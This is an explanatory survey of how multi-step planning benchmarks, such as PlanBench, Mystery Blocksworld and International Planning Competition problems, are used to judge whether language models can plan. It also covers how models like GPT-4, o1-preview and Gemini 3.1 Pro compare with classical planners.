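# Multi-step planning benchmarks and the ARC-AGI tests as evidence of long-term planning in AI systems

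## What planning is, and what a test of it must show

In artificial intelligence, planning is the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Since the 1960s, researchers have written programs, called planners, that do only this. Language models, which developers train to continue text, can now also write plans on request and carry out work that lasts for hours. How far ahead such a system can plan affects what work people can safely give it and how much harm it could do in pursuit of a goal that nobody wanted.

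Nobody can directly observe a system's ability to plan, so researchers set it problems that take many steps, count how many it solves, and infer from the count how well it plans. They disagree mostly about that inference, and the disagreement is hard to follow without some older ideas about what a plan is and why finding one is difficult.

### States, actions and plans

A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, as far as the problem requires. In the simplest formal version it is a list of the facts that hold, and any fact missing from the list counts as false. An *action* turns one state into another. It has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the action is possible, and effects, which add some facts to the list and delete others. A *goal* is a set of facts that must hold at the end. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, chosen before anyone carries it out, that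 leads from the starting state to a state in which the goal holds. Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Heuristic Search Planner 2.0*, write the effect of an action *a* on a state *s* as

s′ = s − Del(a) + Add(a)

where Del(a) and Add(a) are the facts that the action deletes and adds. To check a plan, one applies this formula action by action and looks for the goal in the last state.

The standard illustration is Blocksworld, which has some blocks, a table, and a hand that moves one block at a time. Slaney and Thiébaux concede in *Blocks World* that it has little direct practical significance, but say it has been by far the most common example in the planning literature because it is clear and simple. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) define its actions in *PlanBench*, a set of planning tests for language models. For example, the hand can "put-down" a block only if it is holding that block.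 Afterwards the block is on the table with nothing on top of it, the hand is empty, and the fact that the hand holds the block is removed from the list of facts that are true. The other actions are "pick-up" (from the table), "unstack" (from another block) and "stack" (onto another block). Moving one block therefore takes two actions, one to lift it and one to set it down. Some papers count moves and others count actions, so the same plan can appear twice as long in one paper as in another.

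Researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. *PDDL* (Howe, Knoblock and colleagues, 1998) set out the language for a planning competition, in the hope that standard problem sets in one notation would let people compare planners by experiment. A PDDL problem has two files. The domain file defines the kinds of object, the relations between them and the available actions, and the task file lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. In an example from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), the domain file holds the general rule that trucks can drive between connected cities, and the task file holds one truck in Paris and one package for London.

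The notation lets a program called a validator check plans automatically. It rejects a plan at the first action whose preconditions do not hold, or at the end if the goal has not been reached. A plan that passes is *valid*. It is *optimal* if no other valid plan has fewer actions or, where actions have different costs, a lower total cost. Most competitions and most tests of language models require only a valid plan, and report *coverage*, the number of problems in the set for which a system finds one. Long and Fox, who organised the third International Planning Competition, say this is because optimal plans are generally too hard to find. They still treat plan quality as one of the three things worth measuring, along with speed and coverage.

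### Why finding a plan is hard

A plan is quick to check but can be very slow to find, because the number of possible plans multiplies with every step. With six possible actions at each step, there are 36 sequences of two steps, 7,776 of five, and about 8 × 10^38 of fifty. A computer that checked a billion billion sequences a second would take about 26 trillion years to check all the fifty-step sequences.

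Many of these sequences end in the same state, so a planner can record the states it has reached and skip repeats instead of trying every sequence. Four blocks can stand in only 73 different arrangements, but ten can stand in about 59 million. A planner therefore also needs a *heuristic*, a rough estimate of how far a state is from the goal, to decide where to look first. *Planning as heuristic search* (Bonet and Geffner, 2001) describes a planner that computes these estimates automatically from the formal description of the problem, so one program can handle trucks as well as blocks. This kind of *search*, meaning the comparison of possible futures before acting, can also trade quality for speed. When a setting called W is raised, the planner finds plans faster, but a plan may be up to W times as long as the best one.

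Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that even deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for problems whose states are lists of plain facts. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. "Complete" means the problem is among the hardest in that class. Computer scientists assume that no fast general method exists for such problems, though nobody has proved it.

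Time is the main limit here because plans can be extremely long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle needs 1,023 moves for ten disks and over a million for twenty. A computer can establish that a million-step plan exists without writing it down. It tries each possible halfway state, checks whether one half-length plan leads there and another leads from there to the goal, and splits each half in the same way. It has to remember only about twenty states at a time, but it may have to try an enormous number of them.

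Bylander's result holds even if every action has just two preconditions and two effects. But it concerns the worst case across all possible problems, and particular domains, such as Blocksworld, can be far easier. Bylander points out that a slightly modified version of Blocksworld belongs to a class of problems that computers solve quickly, since one can always unstack every block and then build the goal stacks from the table up.

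### One problem and three ways to solve it

That recipe matters for interpreting a Blocksworld score. Suppose block A is on B, B is on C, and C and D are on the table. The goal is to have A on D and B on C. Moving A onto D achieves this in one move. Unstacking everything and rebuilding takes four moves, two of which take B off C and put it back.

A better rule leaves a block in place if it and every block beneath it are already in their final positions. It moves the misplaced blocks to the table and then puts them where they belong. Only A is misplaced here, so the rule needs two moves.

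| Method | Moves | Block moves | PDDL actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal plan | A to D | 1 | 2 |
| Clear only misplaced blocks | A to table, A to D | 2 | 4 |
| Clear everything and rebuild | A to table, B to table, B to C, A to D | 4 | 8 |

Gupta and Nau (1991), in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning*, showed that the second rule never needs more than twice as many moves as the shortest plan. The argument is short. Every misplaced block has to move at least once in any plan, and the rule moves each of them at most twice. (The example sits exactly at this limit.)

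Finding the shortest plan is harder. Gupta and Nau (1992) proved in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* that it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. They traced the difficulty to what they call deadlocks. Suppose A stands on B and B on C, with D on E beside them, and the goal is one tower with A on E and E on B, and another with D on C. No block can go straight to its final position. D can't go on C until A and B are moved off it, and A can't go on E until D is moved off it. Breaking the deadlock requires moving a block to the table. Starting with A allows a five-move plan, while starting with D takes at least six moves, because A must go to the table anyway.

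A person can see this at a glance with five blocks, but with hundreds the deadlocks overlap, and the hard part is picking the smallest set of blocks that breaks all of them. Gupta and Nau proved that this is hard by starting from a known hard problem, finding the fewest arrows to delete from a network so that no loops remain. They translated the network into stacks of blocks in which every loop becomes a deadlock. If a problem has no deadlocks, a simple procedure always finds an optimal plan by putting a block in its final position whenever it can, without looking further ahead.

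Slaney and Thiébaux's fast, near-optimal methods can solve problems with ten thousand blocks in under a second, according to the title of their 1995 report, whereas their program for optimal plans handles up to about 150 blocks. *Blocks World Revisited* (2001) reports that on large random problems, the plans from the fast methods are on average well below the worst case of twice the optimal length. So even a near-optimal plan is weak evidence that the system that produced it compared alternatives.

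A fixed rule that handles one block at a time and never looks ahead can therefore produce a valid plan, which is a practical concern for anyone marking a test. In a worked example from Valmeekam and colleagues, OpenAI's 2023 language model GPT-4 had to put an orange block on a red one. It first took the red block off a blue one unnecessarily, using six actions where four would do. The benchmark counted this valid plan as a success. Corrêa and colleagues report that a much stronger model, Google's Gemini, often moved every block to the table before building the goal arrangement.

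One response is to score optimality too, but that helps only if the problems are chosen carefully. In most of the problem sets in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026), a simple formula gives the length of the shortest plan. It counts two actions for every block that lies on top of a needed block, and two more for every needed block after the first. A system can find the shortest plan for these problems without comparing alternatives, by clearing the way to each needed block and then stacking it. A more informative variant put two needed blocks in each tower. Gemini's plans for that variant were valid about as often as for the others, but were optimal less often.

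A plan made by following a rule is still a real plan, and it is good enough for someone who wants blocks moved. How the plan was made starts to matter when researchers treat the score as evidence about problems for which no one has a rule.

### What else a long task requires

A Blocksworld problem comes with its rules and goal written out, but longer tasks seldom do. Suppose a shop asks an AI system to do something about the slow checkout page on its website. The system has to find out how the site's code behaves (*learning the rules*) and decide what would count as fixed (*choosing a goal*). It then has to select a sequence of changes (*planning* in the strict sense), make those changes without slips (*carrying out the plan*), and think again when the second change breaks the payment form (*revising the plan*). A failure at any of these five steps can make the whole task fail, and a score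 that records only success or failure would be the same whichever step went wrong.

PlanBench tests some of these abilities separately. Only two of its eight kinds of test require a new plan from scratch; one accepts any valid plan, and the other requires an optimal one. In others, the model has to work out what state a given sequence of actions leads to, or find a new plan after an unexpected change. The prompt supplies the rules and the goal, so a failure can't be explained by the need to learn the rules or choose a goal. But supplying them also removes much of what makes real work long. Other tests are more realistic, but their failures are harder to interpret. ARC-AGI-3, for instance, puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions.

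The type of model taking the test also matters. A *language model* writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so it writes its first action before its last. We can't tell from the answer alone whether the model had settled the later steps when it wrote the first, although the definition of a plan depends on this. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. This lets it try a sequence of actions, find the mistake and drop the sequence, which are at least the basic steps of search. The amount of reasoning is limited, and in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its entire allowance of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a single problem.

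A model also has a *context limit*, the largest amount of text it can take in at once. On long tasks, the record of what has happened so far can exceed this limit. Developers therefore wrap the model in a *harness*, software that feeds it observations, keeps its memory and passes on its actions. A common technique is *compaction*, which summarises older context so that the session still fits. A harness may also give the model tools. If one were a classical planner, the plans would be excellent but would tell us very little about the model's own ability to plan. Corrêa and colleagues switched tool use off for this sort of reason, but a test of month-long work could hardly go without tools.

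### When a score can stand for an ability

A test score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for something that cannot be measured directly. Psychologists have long faced this problem with intelligence tests, and they use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it does. They have no single check for it and usually look at how the score relates to other things.

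A test of planning should agree with other measures of the same ability. A model that does well at stacking blocks because it can plan should also do well at routing trucks. But scores from AI systems can agree even when the tests measure different abilities, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything.

A planning score should also differ from measures of other abilities. If it rises and falls exactly with skill at copying long lists without error, it may be measuring copying. *Obfuscation* is one way to check for a dependence on familiar words. The researcher replaces names such as "block" and "stack" with arbitrary ones and leaves the structure of the problem unchanged. This doesn't affect a classical planner's performance, so a drop in a language model's score shows how much that score depended on the names. The rebuild rule poses a similar problem, because it would produce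 a valid plan for every Blocksworld problem but could not solve any package-delivery problem.

Finally, the score should predict later performance. This requirement matters most to someone deciding whether to trust a system with a month-long project. It is also the hardest to check, because developers have usually replaced the model by the time its later performance can be observed. A test can meet the first two requirements and still fail this one, for instance if the system does plan but its planning is seldom what limits it on long jobs.

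Researchers who would accept most of this still interpret the scores differently. Valmeekam and colleagues warn that on everyday tasks it is hard to tell whether a model is planning or retrieving something from its training text. Corrêa and colleagues reply that the best models now match dedicated planners on newly made competition problems, and that the question of whether models can plan is nearly settled. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, emphasises tasks that no system could have practised. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a system can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. Some critics think many failures on long problems come from execution errors or output limits, and so are weak evidence about planning. Others doubt that a score achieved with an elaborate harness should be credited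 to the model at all. Some researchers would rather look for plans inside the model, because its answer alone cannot show whether it chose the last step before writing the first.

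## The case that high scores come from familiar problems

A language model's training text contains recipes, travel guides, repair manuals and worked solutions to well-known puzzles. When someone asks the model for a plan, it may recall a similar one and change the details, without working out what each action would do. Subbarao Kambhampati and Karthik Valmeekam, computer scientists at Arizona State University, have argued that ordinary language models produce plans in roughly this way. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) calls this "approximate retrieval".

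On everyday tasks, a recalled plan is usually good enough. The steps for making coffee are much the same in every kitchen, and they rarely interfere with one another. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) notes that many early claims about planning in language models rested on household tasks of this kind. Blocksworld is more demanding, because a block placed too early may have to be moved again, but decades of solved examples are in print. A recalled plan can be the same list of actions as a worked-out one, and a validator will accept either.

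Kambhampati and Valmeekam accept that models sometimes write valid plans, but doubt that a model would do as well on a problem that resembles nothing in its training text. Obfuscation can test this because it removes the familiar words while leaving the problem equally hard.

### How PlanBench works

PlanBench grades answers without human judges. A program generates a random problem in PDDL, and a classical planner called Fast Downward finds a reference plan. Templates turn the problem into English. In the standard set-up, the model receives the full rules, one or more solved examples and a new problem. It must write one action per line so that a program can translate its answer back into PDDL. The validator VAL then checks the result. An answer counts as wrong if the program can't extract a plan from it.

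Valmeekam and colleagues began with 600 Blocksworld problems and 285 from Logistics, in which trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities. Corrêa and colleagues point out that the Blocksworld problems are small, with at most five blocks and optimal plans of at most 16 actions. Five blocks can be arranged in only 501 ways, which a simple program could list. The number of possible plans therefore can't explain a failure on these problems, and a success is little evidence that a system can make long plans.

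GPT-4's Blocksworld scores on the eight kinds of test varied widely:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan generation | Find any valid plan | 34% |
| Cost-optimal planning | Find a plan with the lowest cost | 33% |
| Plan verification | Decide whether a plan works and, if not, find a fault | 59% |
| Reasoning about execution | Work out the state that a sequence of actions leads to | 32% |
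| Replanning | Find a new plan after an unexpected change | 48% |
| Plan generalisation | Extend the pattern of an example plan to a new problem | 28% |
| Plan reuse | Solve a problem that needs only the beginning of an example plan | 65% |
| Goal reformulation | Solve the example problem again with its goal restated | 58–87% |

The highest scores came on plan reuse and goal reformulation, where GPT-4 could often succeed by copying from the example in the prompt. It did badly at predicting the state that a sequence of actions leads to. A system that planned by imagining the consequences of its actions would need this skill.

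GPT-4's failures also fit the retrieval view. Classical planners generally find short plans more easily than long ones, but GPT-4 was not reliably better on problems with shorter solutions. Valmeekam and colleagues also graded its plans more leniently, ignoring every precondition and every fact that an action deletes. Under this check, a plan fails only if some part of the goal is not true at the start and no action in the plan makes it true. Many of GPT-4's plans still failed, so reordering their steps would not have fixed them.

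### What changing the names can show

All of this is indirect. For a more direct test, Valmeekam and colleagues made an obfuscated version with misleading names, called Mystery Blocksworld.

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
| --- | --- |
| Pick up a block from the table | Attack |
| Put a block down on the table | Succumb |
| Stack a block on another | Overcome |
| Unstack a block from another | Feast |
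| The block has nothing on top | Province |
| The block is on the table | Planet |
| The hand is empty | Harmony |
| The hand holds the block | Pain |
| One block is on another | Craves |

In one problem, object b craves object c, and the goal is for c to crave b. The solution is to feast b from c, succumb b, attack c, and overcome c from b. In ordinary terms, a hand lifts block b off block c, puts it on the table, picks up c, and stacks it on b.

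A model could solve such problems by applying the rules in the prompt. It would check whether an action's preconditions hold, update the list of facts and look for an action that brings the goal closer. Mystery Blocksworld supplies every rule needed to do this, so the model's score should hardly change. If the model instead recalls text about stacking blocks, its score should drop sharply, because that text contains no plans about feasting and craving. Harder planning problems can't explain a large drop, since Fast Downward solves all 600 problems in both versions.

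### From GPT-4 to o1

With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 206 of the 600 ordinary problems. It solved 26 with the misleading names and 12 when random strings of letters and digits replaced them. Valmeekam and colleagues later compared several models without a worked example:

| Model | Solved with ordinary names (of 600) | Solved in Mystery Blocksworld (of 600) |
| --- | --- | --- |
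| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 0 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |

Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, released in 2024, solved 166 more ordinary problems than GPT-4 but only four more obfuscated ones. If the models had become better at planning in general, one would expect both numbers to rise. This is probably the best evidence for the retrieval view, but it is not conclusive, because a plan counts as correct only if every action in it is right. A model that got each action right half the time would complete an eight-action plan about once in 256 attempts, so real progress could leave the score close to zero.

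In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It solved nearly all the ordinary problems and more than half of the obfuscated ones. Mystery Blocksworld had been public for some time, so its odd vocabulary could have been in the training data. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore generated a new version with random strings as names, and o1-preview still solved 224 of 600 problems. On 200 Logistics problems, it scored 94% with the ordinary names and 52% with random ones.

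If obfuscation prevents models from relying on familiar wording, recalled text about blocks can't explain these results. Valmeekam and colleagues accepted this and wrote that o1 seemed to be an "approximate reasoner", whereas earlier models had been approximate retrievers. But they found that the improvement was neither general nor robust.

One reason was that o1-preview did worse on problems that needed longer plans. The researchers gave it 110 larger problems with ordinary names, 6 to 20 blocks, and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps. It solved 26 of them, mostly ones that needed fewer than 28 steps. A system that reliably followed the unstack-and-rebuild rule would only have had to write longer answers. But the amount of reasoning o1-preview produced levelled off as the problems got harder, and the researchers suspected that OpenAI had capped it. The result shows that this model was unreliable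 on longer problems, but not whether it failed because it lacked the ability or because its reasoning was capped.

They also took 100 easy problems and made the goals impossible, for instance by requiring block C to be on block D and D to be on C at the same time, which can be seen to be impossible without any search. o1-preview identified only 27 of the problems as unsolvable. It wrote a full plan for 54 and gave an empty plan for the other 19. When the problems used random names, it recognised 16% of the impossible ones and wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. On the retrieval view, we would expect confident plans for impossible goals, because the model can always recall something that resembles a plan.

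OpenAI has long since replaced o1-preview, so its scores are out of date. In later tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only about 6% fewer problems when random strings replaced the names.

Models in this period also did poorly on some problems written in everyday language. TravelPlanner, an early test of this kind, requires an itinerary of three to seven days that fits a traveller's requests, chosen from lists of flights, hotels and restaurants. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview all the necessary information in advance, and it solved 10% of 180 problems. The previous best for a model answering directly was GPT-4 Turbo's 4.4%. The researchers class the task as scheduling, because the difficulty is in making choices that satisfy many limits at once, whereas in strict planning each action changes what is possible next. TravelPlanner is therefore weak evidence about strict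 planning, but it does show that knowing a great deal of travel writing was not enough to solve most of the problems.

### Odd names also make a text harder to read

The weak point in the obfuscation argument is its assumption that renaming changes nothing a planner needs. This is true for Fast Downward, which is designed so that names don't affect its planning. But a language model, like a person, has to read the rules and keep track of them, and most people would make more mistakes with "province" and "pain" than with "clear" and "holding". Ordinary names can legitimately help, for instance by reminding the reader that picking something up leaves it in one's hand. Without this help, a model might fail even if it attempts to plan.

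Replacing words with random strings also changes how the text is tokenized. A common word such as "stack" may be a single token, while a string of 16 letters and digits is split into many. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) acknowledges that a change in score after renaming may partly reflect the different tokenization rather than the loss of meaning.

Valmeekam and colleagues tried to address the reading problem by explaining every name in GPT-4's prompt. "Harmony", for example, meant an empty hand, and "attack" meant picking a block up from the table. The prompt also suggested that the model work in ordinary terms and translate its answer back. GPT-4 could translate well and could solve about a third of the ordinary problems, so a model able to combine the two skills should have regained much of the score it lost when the names were changed. It solved only 10% of the renamed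 problems. That counts against the idea that GPT-4 failed just because it didn't know what the words meant. But GPT-4 was not a reasoning model, and translating, planning and translating back in one answer is harder than planning alone.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the names for actions and facts with meaningless ones. Qwen 2.5-72B, an ordinary language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 67.5% with the original names and 40% with all of them replaced. The lost plans came from malformed actions and from actions whose preconditions did not hold. A system that had trouble keeping the rules straight would be expected to make these mistakes, but so would a system that had never used the rules. With only 40 problems, the size of the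 drop is uncertain. Still, a model that could only recall plans about blocks should not have solved 40% of the problems with all the action and fact names replaced.

Some names reduce planning success much more than others. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained one model to invent names that would make another model's plans fail. These names could cut planning success by over 70%. Because they were selected to cause failure, the result is close to a worst case and is weak evidence about the effect of names a model would normally encounter. But Obadinma and Zhu also report that the models still partly understood the renamed rules while their reasoning got worse, which suggests that difficulty reading the rules was only part of the problem.

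Renaming can also fail to disguise a familiar problem. Corrêa and colleagues read the reasoning that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote while working on problems with random names, and found that it consistently recognised four of the eight domains. From the structure of the rules, it identified Sokoban, in which a worker pushes boxes around a grid. Once a model has recognised a problem, it can use what it has learned about solving it. A small drop in score after renaming is therefore weaker evidence of planning than it appears, at least in domains the model can recognise.

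A more demanding test would use problems that are unfamiliar in structure as well as in name. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* reports an attempt at this, in which a model trained on ten planning domains was tested on two that were not part of that training. Its high scores did not carry over to the new domains. Most of its plans there followed the format and respected the preconditions, so misreading the rules would not easily explain the failures. The plans often looped or wandered without reaching the goal, because the model had learned to take legal steps but not how to choose among them. The paper acknowledges that ten training domains may be too few, so the result supports the familiarity view for models trained in this way but doesn't settle it for larger ones.

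### Letting a checker decide

Kambhampati and his colleagues concluded from their criticism that a separate program should check models' plans, since models are good at suggesting plans but poor at guaranteeing that they are valid. In their proposal, LLM-Modulo, a language model writes a plan, which then goes to a sound checker, meaning one that never accepts an invalid plan. If the plan fails, the checker sends the problems it found back to the model, which tries again. The loop ends when a plan passes or the allowed attempts run out. The system may therefore return no plan, but any plan it does return is valid under the checker's rules.

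Valmeekam and colleagues tried this with o1-preview on the problems it had found hardest:

| Problems | Alone | With a checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld, 20 or more steps | 24% | 98% |
| Sokoban | 13% | 44% |
| TravelPlanner | 10% | 65% |
| Trip planning, ten cities | 4% | 16% |

The Blocksworld result took seven rounds, and repeated guessing would account for much of it. If o1-preview had a 24% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, seven independent attempts would solve about 85% of them. Since some problems are harder than others, the real figure for retries without feedback would be lower, so the checker's feedback probably helped as well. The researchers couldn't tell how the model used that feedback, because OpenAI kept the model's reasoning hidden.

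These gains complicate the claim that the model could not plan long Blocksworld problems. It could produce a valid plan for nearly all of them within a few attempts, but it could not reliably tell which attempt was valid. This matters little when a sound checker is available. Most long projects don't have one, so the model's score without a checker is more relevant to them.

Other hybrids give the search to a classical planner. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) has a model read a description in ordinary language and write the PDDL files. The description leaves out the preconditions and effects, so the model has to infer them. For up to 50 rounds, the model can check its syntax, run Fast Downward and ask a second model to criticise the resulting plan. The researchers then run the final plan in a simulator that gave the model no feedback while it worked. This method solved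 89.6% of 106 problems, which had plans of 2 to 557 steps, while models that wrote the plans directly solved at most 74.5%.

The planner's guarantee holds only if the files it receives are correct. In one domain, a robot arm moves coloured rings between pegs, and a ring can't move while another lies on top of it. If the model leaves that rule out, Fast Downward can return a plan that is valid according to the files but fails in the simulation. The model describes the problem and Fast Downward does the planning, so the 89.6% score mainly measures how well the model describes problems.

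## The case that frontier models can now plan

Corrêa and colleagues gave language models new problems from a planning competition, with one attempt at each and no tools, planner or checker to help. They also ran the competition's winning programs on the same problems. In the first version of their paper, from November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 roughly matched a standard planner called LAMA. A revised version added Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved more problems than any of the three planners in the comparison.

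### Models against competition winners

The researchers generated 45 new problems for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, keeping within the competition's range of problem sizes. The prompt contained the two PDDL files, solved examples from two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. The validator VAL checked every plan.

The planners were LAMA, which many earlier studies had used for comparison, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had each won a track of the 2023 competition. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. The researchers also made an obfuscated version of every problem by replacing the names with random strings.

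| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

These problems are far larger than PlanBench's. The Blocksworld set runs from 5 to 477 blocks, and LAMA's longest plan for it has 1,194 steps. These figures don't show how large a problem any model solved, although Bohnet and colleagues cite the study as proof that models can solve problems of that size.

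OpenAI's models improved sharply between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the original problems and none of the renamed ones, while GPT-5 solved 205 of the original problems and 152 of the renamed ones. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning probably explains most of the difference.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu is less certain, because each model had only one attempt per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport problems with random names than with ordinary ones, and Gemini 3 Pro did the same in Blocksworld. Random names should not make a problem easier, so differences of this size in a single domain are probably due to chance. The results suggest that the best model performs about as well as the best planners on this set, but an 11-problem lead is too small to show that it is better.

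### Did the models recognise the problems?

Because the problems were new, no model could have memorised their solutions. But the domains were public, and a model could have learned a method for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names. If it relied on recognition, it should have lost many more problems in the four it did not recognise.

| Domain | Task | Recognised when renamed | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary names (of 45) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names (of 45) | Scorpion Maidu (of 45) |
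| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Yes | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Floortile | Paint floor tiles in a pattern | Yes | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto target squares | Yes | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by road | Yes | 30 | 34 | 33 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | No | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | No | 36 | 35 | 45 |
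| Rovers | Collect samples and images on a planet | No | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | No | 45 | 44 | 30 |

Gemini's total fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. This is good evidence that its score on the renamed problems did not depend on identifying the domain.

A model can use a method it has learned for lifts without writing that the problem is about a lift, and this kind of familiarity is harder to rule out. Models can also work out what a renamed problem is about from its structure when asked. Obadinma and Zhu asked o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to translate a renamed domain back into ordinary terms, and its success on one task rose from 60% to 98%. Gemini may do something similar without being asked, which could be one reason it wrote much more reasoning on the renamed problems.

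Even so, the retrieval view has to change to fit these results. Recalling a similar plan and altering a few details would seldom produce a valid plan of several hundred steps for a problem with new objects and a new starting state. A model could plausibly have learned a general method for a kind of problem and applied it to each case. Human experts do this too, and most people would call it planning. But a method learned for one kind of problem may not help with another.

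### What a coverage total leaves out

Gemini's total of 245 combines very different results, and its ranking depends on which domains the set includes. It solved every Spanner problem but only 16 of 45 in Rovers, where LAMA solved 34. Corrêa and colleagues observe that the models do especially well in domains with repetitive action patterns, such as Childsnack and Spanner. Without those two domains, Gemini would have solved 156 problems and finished behind Scorpion Maidu (181), LAMA (171) and DecStar (158). If the set had instead left out Rovers and Miconic, Gemini would have beaten Scorpion Maidu by 193 to 158.

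Spanner shows why a model can beat a planner without being better at search. A worker walks along a one-way path to a gate with loose nuts, and each spanner along the path can tighten only one nut. The rule "pick up every spanner you pass" solves every solvable problem. A general planner doesn't have this rule, so if it leaves a spanner behind, it may explore a huge number of continuations from a position where success is already impossible. LAMA, a general planner, solved only 15 of these problems.

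Long plans can also come from simple rules. GPT-5 wrote a valid Miconic plan of 1,729 steps. This was impressively accurate, since a system that got each action right 99.9% of the time would complete a plan of that length less than one time in five. But it may not have required looking ahead, because fetching passengers one at a time takes at most four actions each, or 1,880 actions for the 470 passengers in the largest problem. LAMA solved all 45 Miconic problems in at most 1,438 steps each, so its plan for the same problem was at least 291 steps shorter.

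A plan that is longer than necessary still counts fully toward coverage, as do the unstack-and-rebuild plans that Gemini often wrote in Blocksworld. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible.

The total also doesn't account for the computing resources each system used. The planners ran on one processor core and typically needed only seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 alone requires over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. This difference matters much more for choosing a tool for a delivery company than for judging whether models can plan at all.

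### Can a model find the shortest plan?

Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems for which they could calculate the length of the shortest plan. They treated each problem as a *path-star graph*, a network of separate paths leading out from one central point, with the table as the centre and each tower as a path.

Suppose b1 stands on b7, b7 on b4, and b4 on b2, and the goal requires b4. The model has to work out that b7 and b1 are in the way. But the prompt lists the facts in scrambled order, so facts about other towers may come between "b7 is on b4" and "b1 is on b7". The model has to link the facts about this tower one by one until it reaches the top. The researchers can make this harder by adding towers, making them taller, or requiring more blocks.

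The researchers built four sets of problems. High Towers keeps the number of towers at 12 and raises their height from 8 to almost 1,000 blocks. Harvest adds more and more towers, with one needed block in each. Interleaved Harvest puts two needed blocks in each tower and arranges the goal so that the solver has to keep switching between towers. Grand Challenge increases everything together. For comparison, they ran LAMA and a planner that guarantees optimal plans, each with a 60-second limit.

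| Problem set | Problems | Gemini 3 Pro, valid plans | Gemini 3 Pro, optimal plans | LAMA, valid plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grand Challenge | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| Harvest | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| High Towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Interleaved Harvest | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |

The optimal planner solved almost none of the problems within the time limit. Gemini's successes include an optimal plan of 766 actions for a problem with 104 needed blocks.

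The abstract says models track the theoretical optimum "with near-perfect precision". That is true of the plans that worked in High Towers and Grand Challenge, but across all four sets Gemini found a valid plan for only 61 of 174 problems. Since the researchers kept raising the difficulty until nearly everything failed, this proportion partly reflects how far they went. (The main text also gives a success rate of about 58% for both Harvest sets, while the detailed results imply 33% and 36%.)

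LAMA's failure doesn't show that Gemini searches better. LAMA had one minute here, compared with 30 minutes in the study by Corrêa and colleagues, where it solved 28 of 45 Blocksworld problems. More importantly, the simple clear-and-stack method already described solves every problem in High Towers, Harvest and Grand Challenge, whereas LAMA has to treat them as general search problems.

In Interleaved Harvest, that method no longer gives the shortest plan. A needed block near the top of a tower may have to move before the goal tower is ready for it. The shortest plan times the clearing so that such a block can go straight to its final position. With 8 towers, LAMA found the optimal plan of 84 actions, while Gemini used 110. With 12 towers, Gemini used 182 actions and LAMA used 260, while the optimal plan took 152. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that Gemini switches to a less efficient method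 when its usual one doesn't suit the problem.

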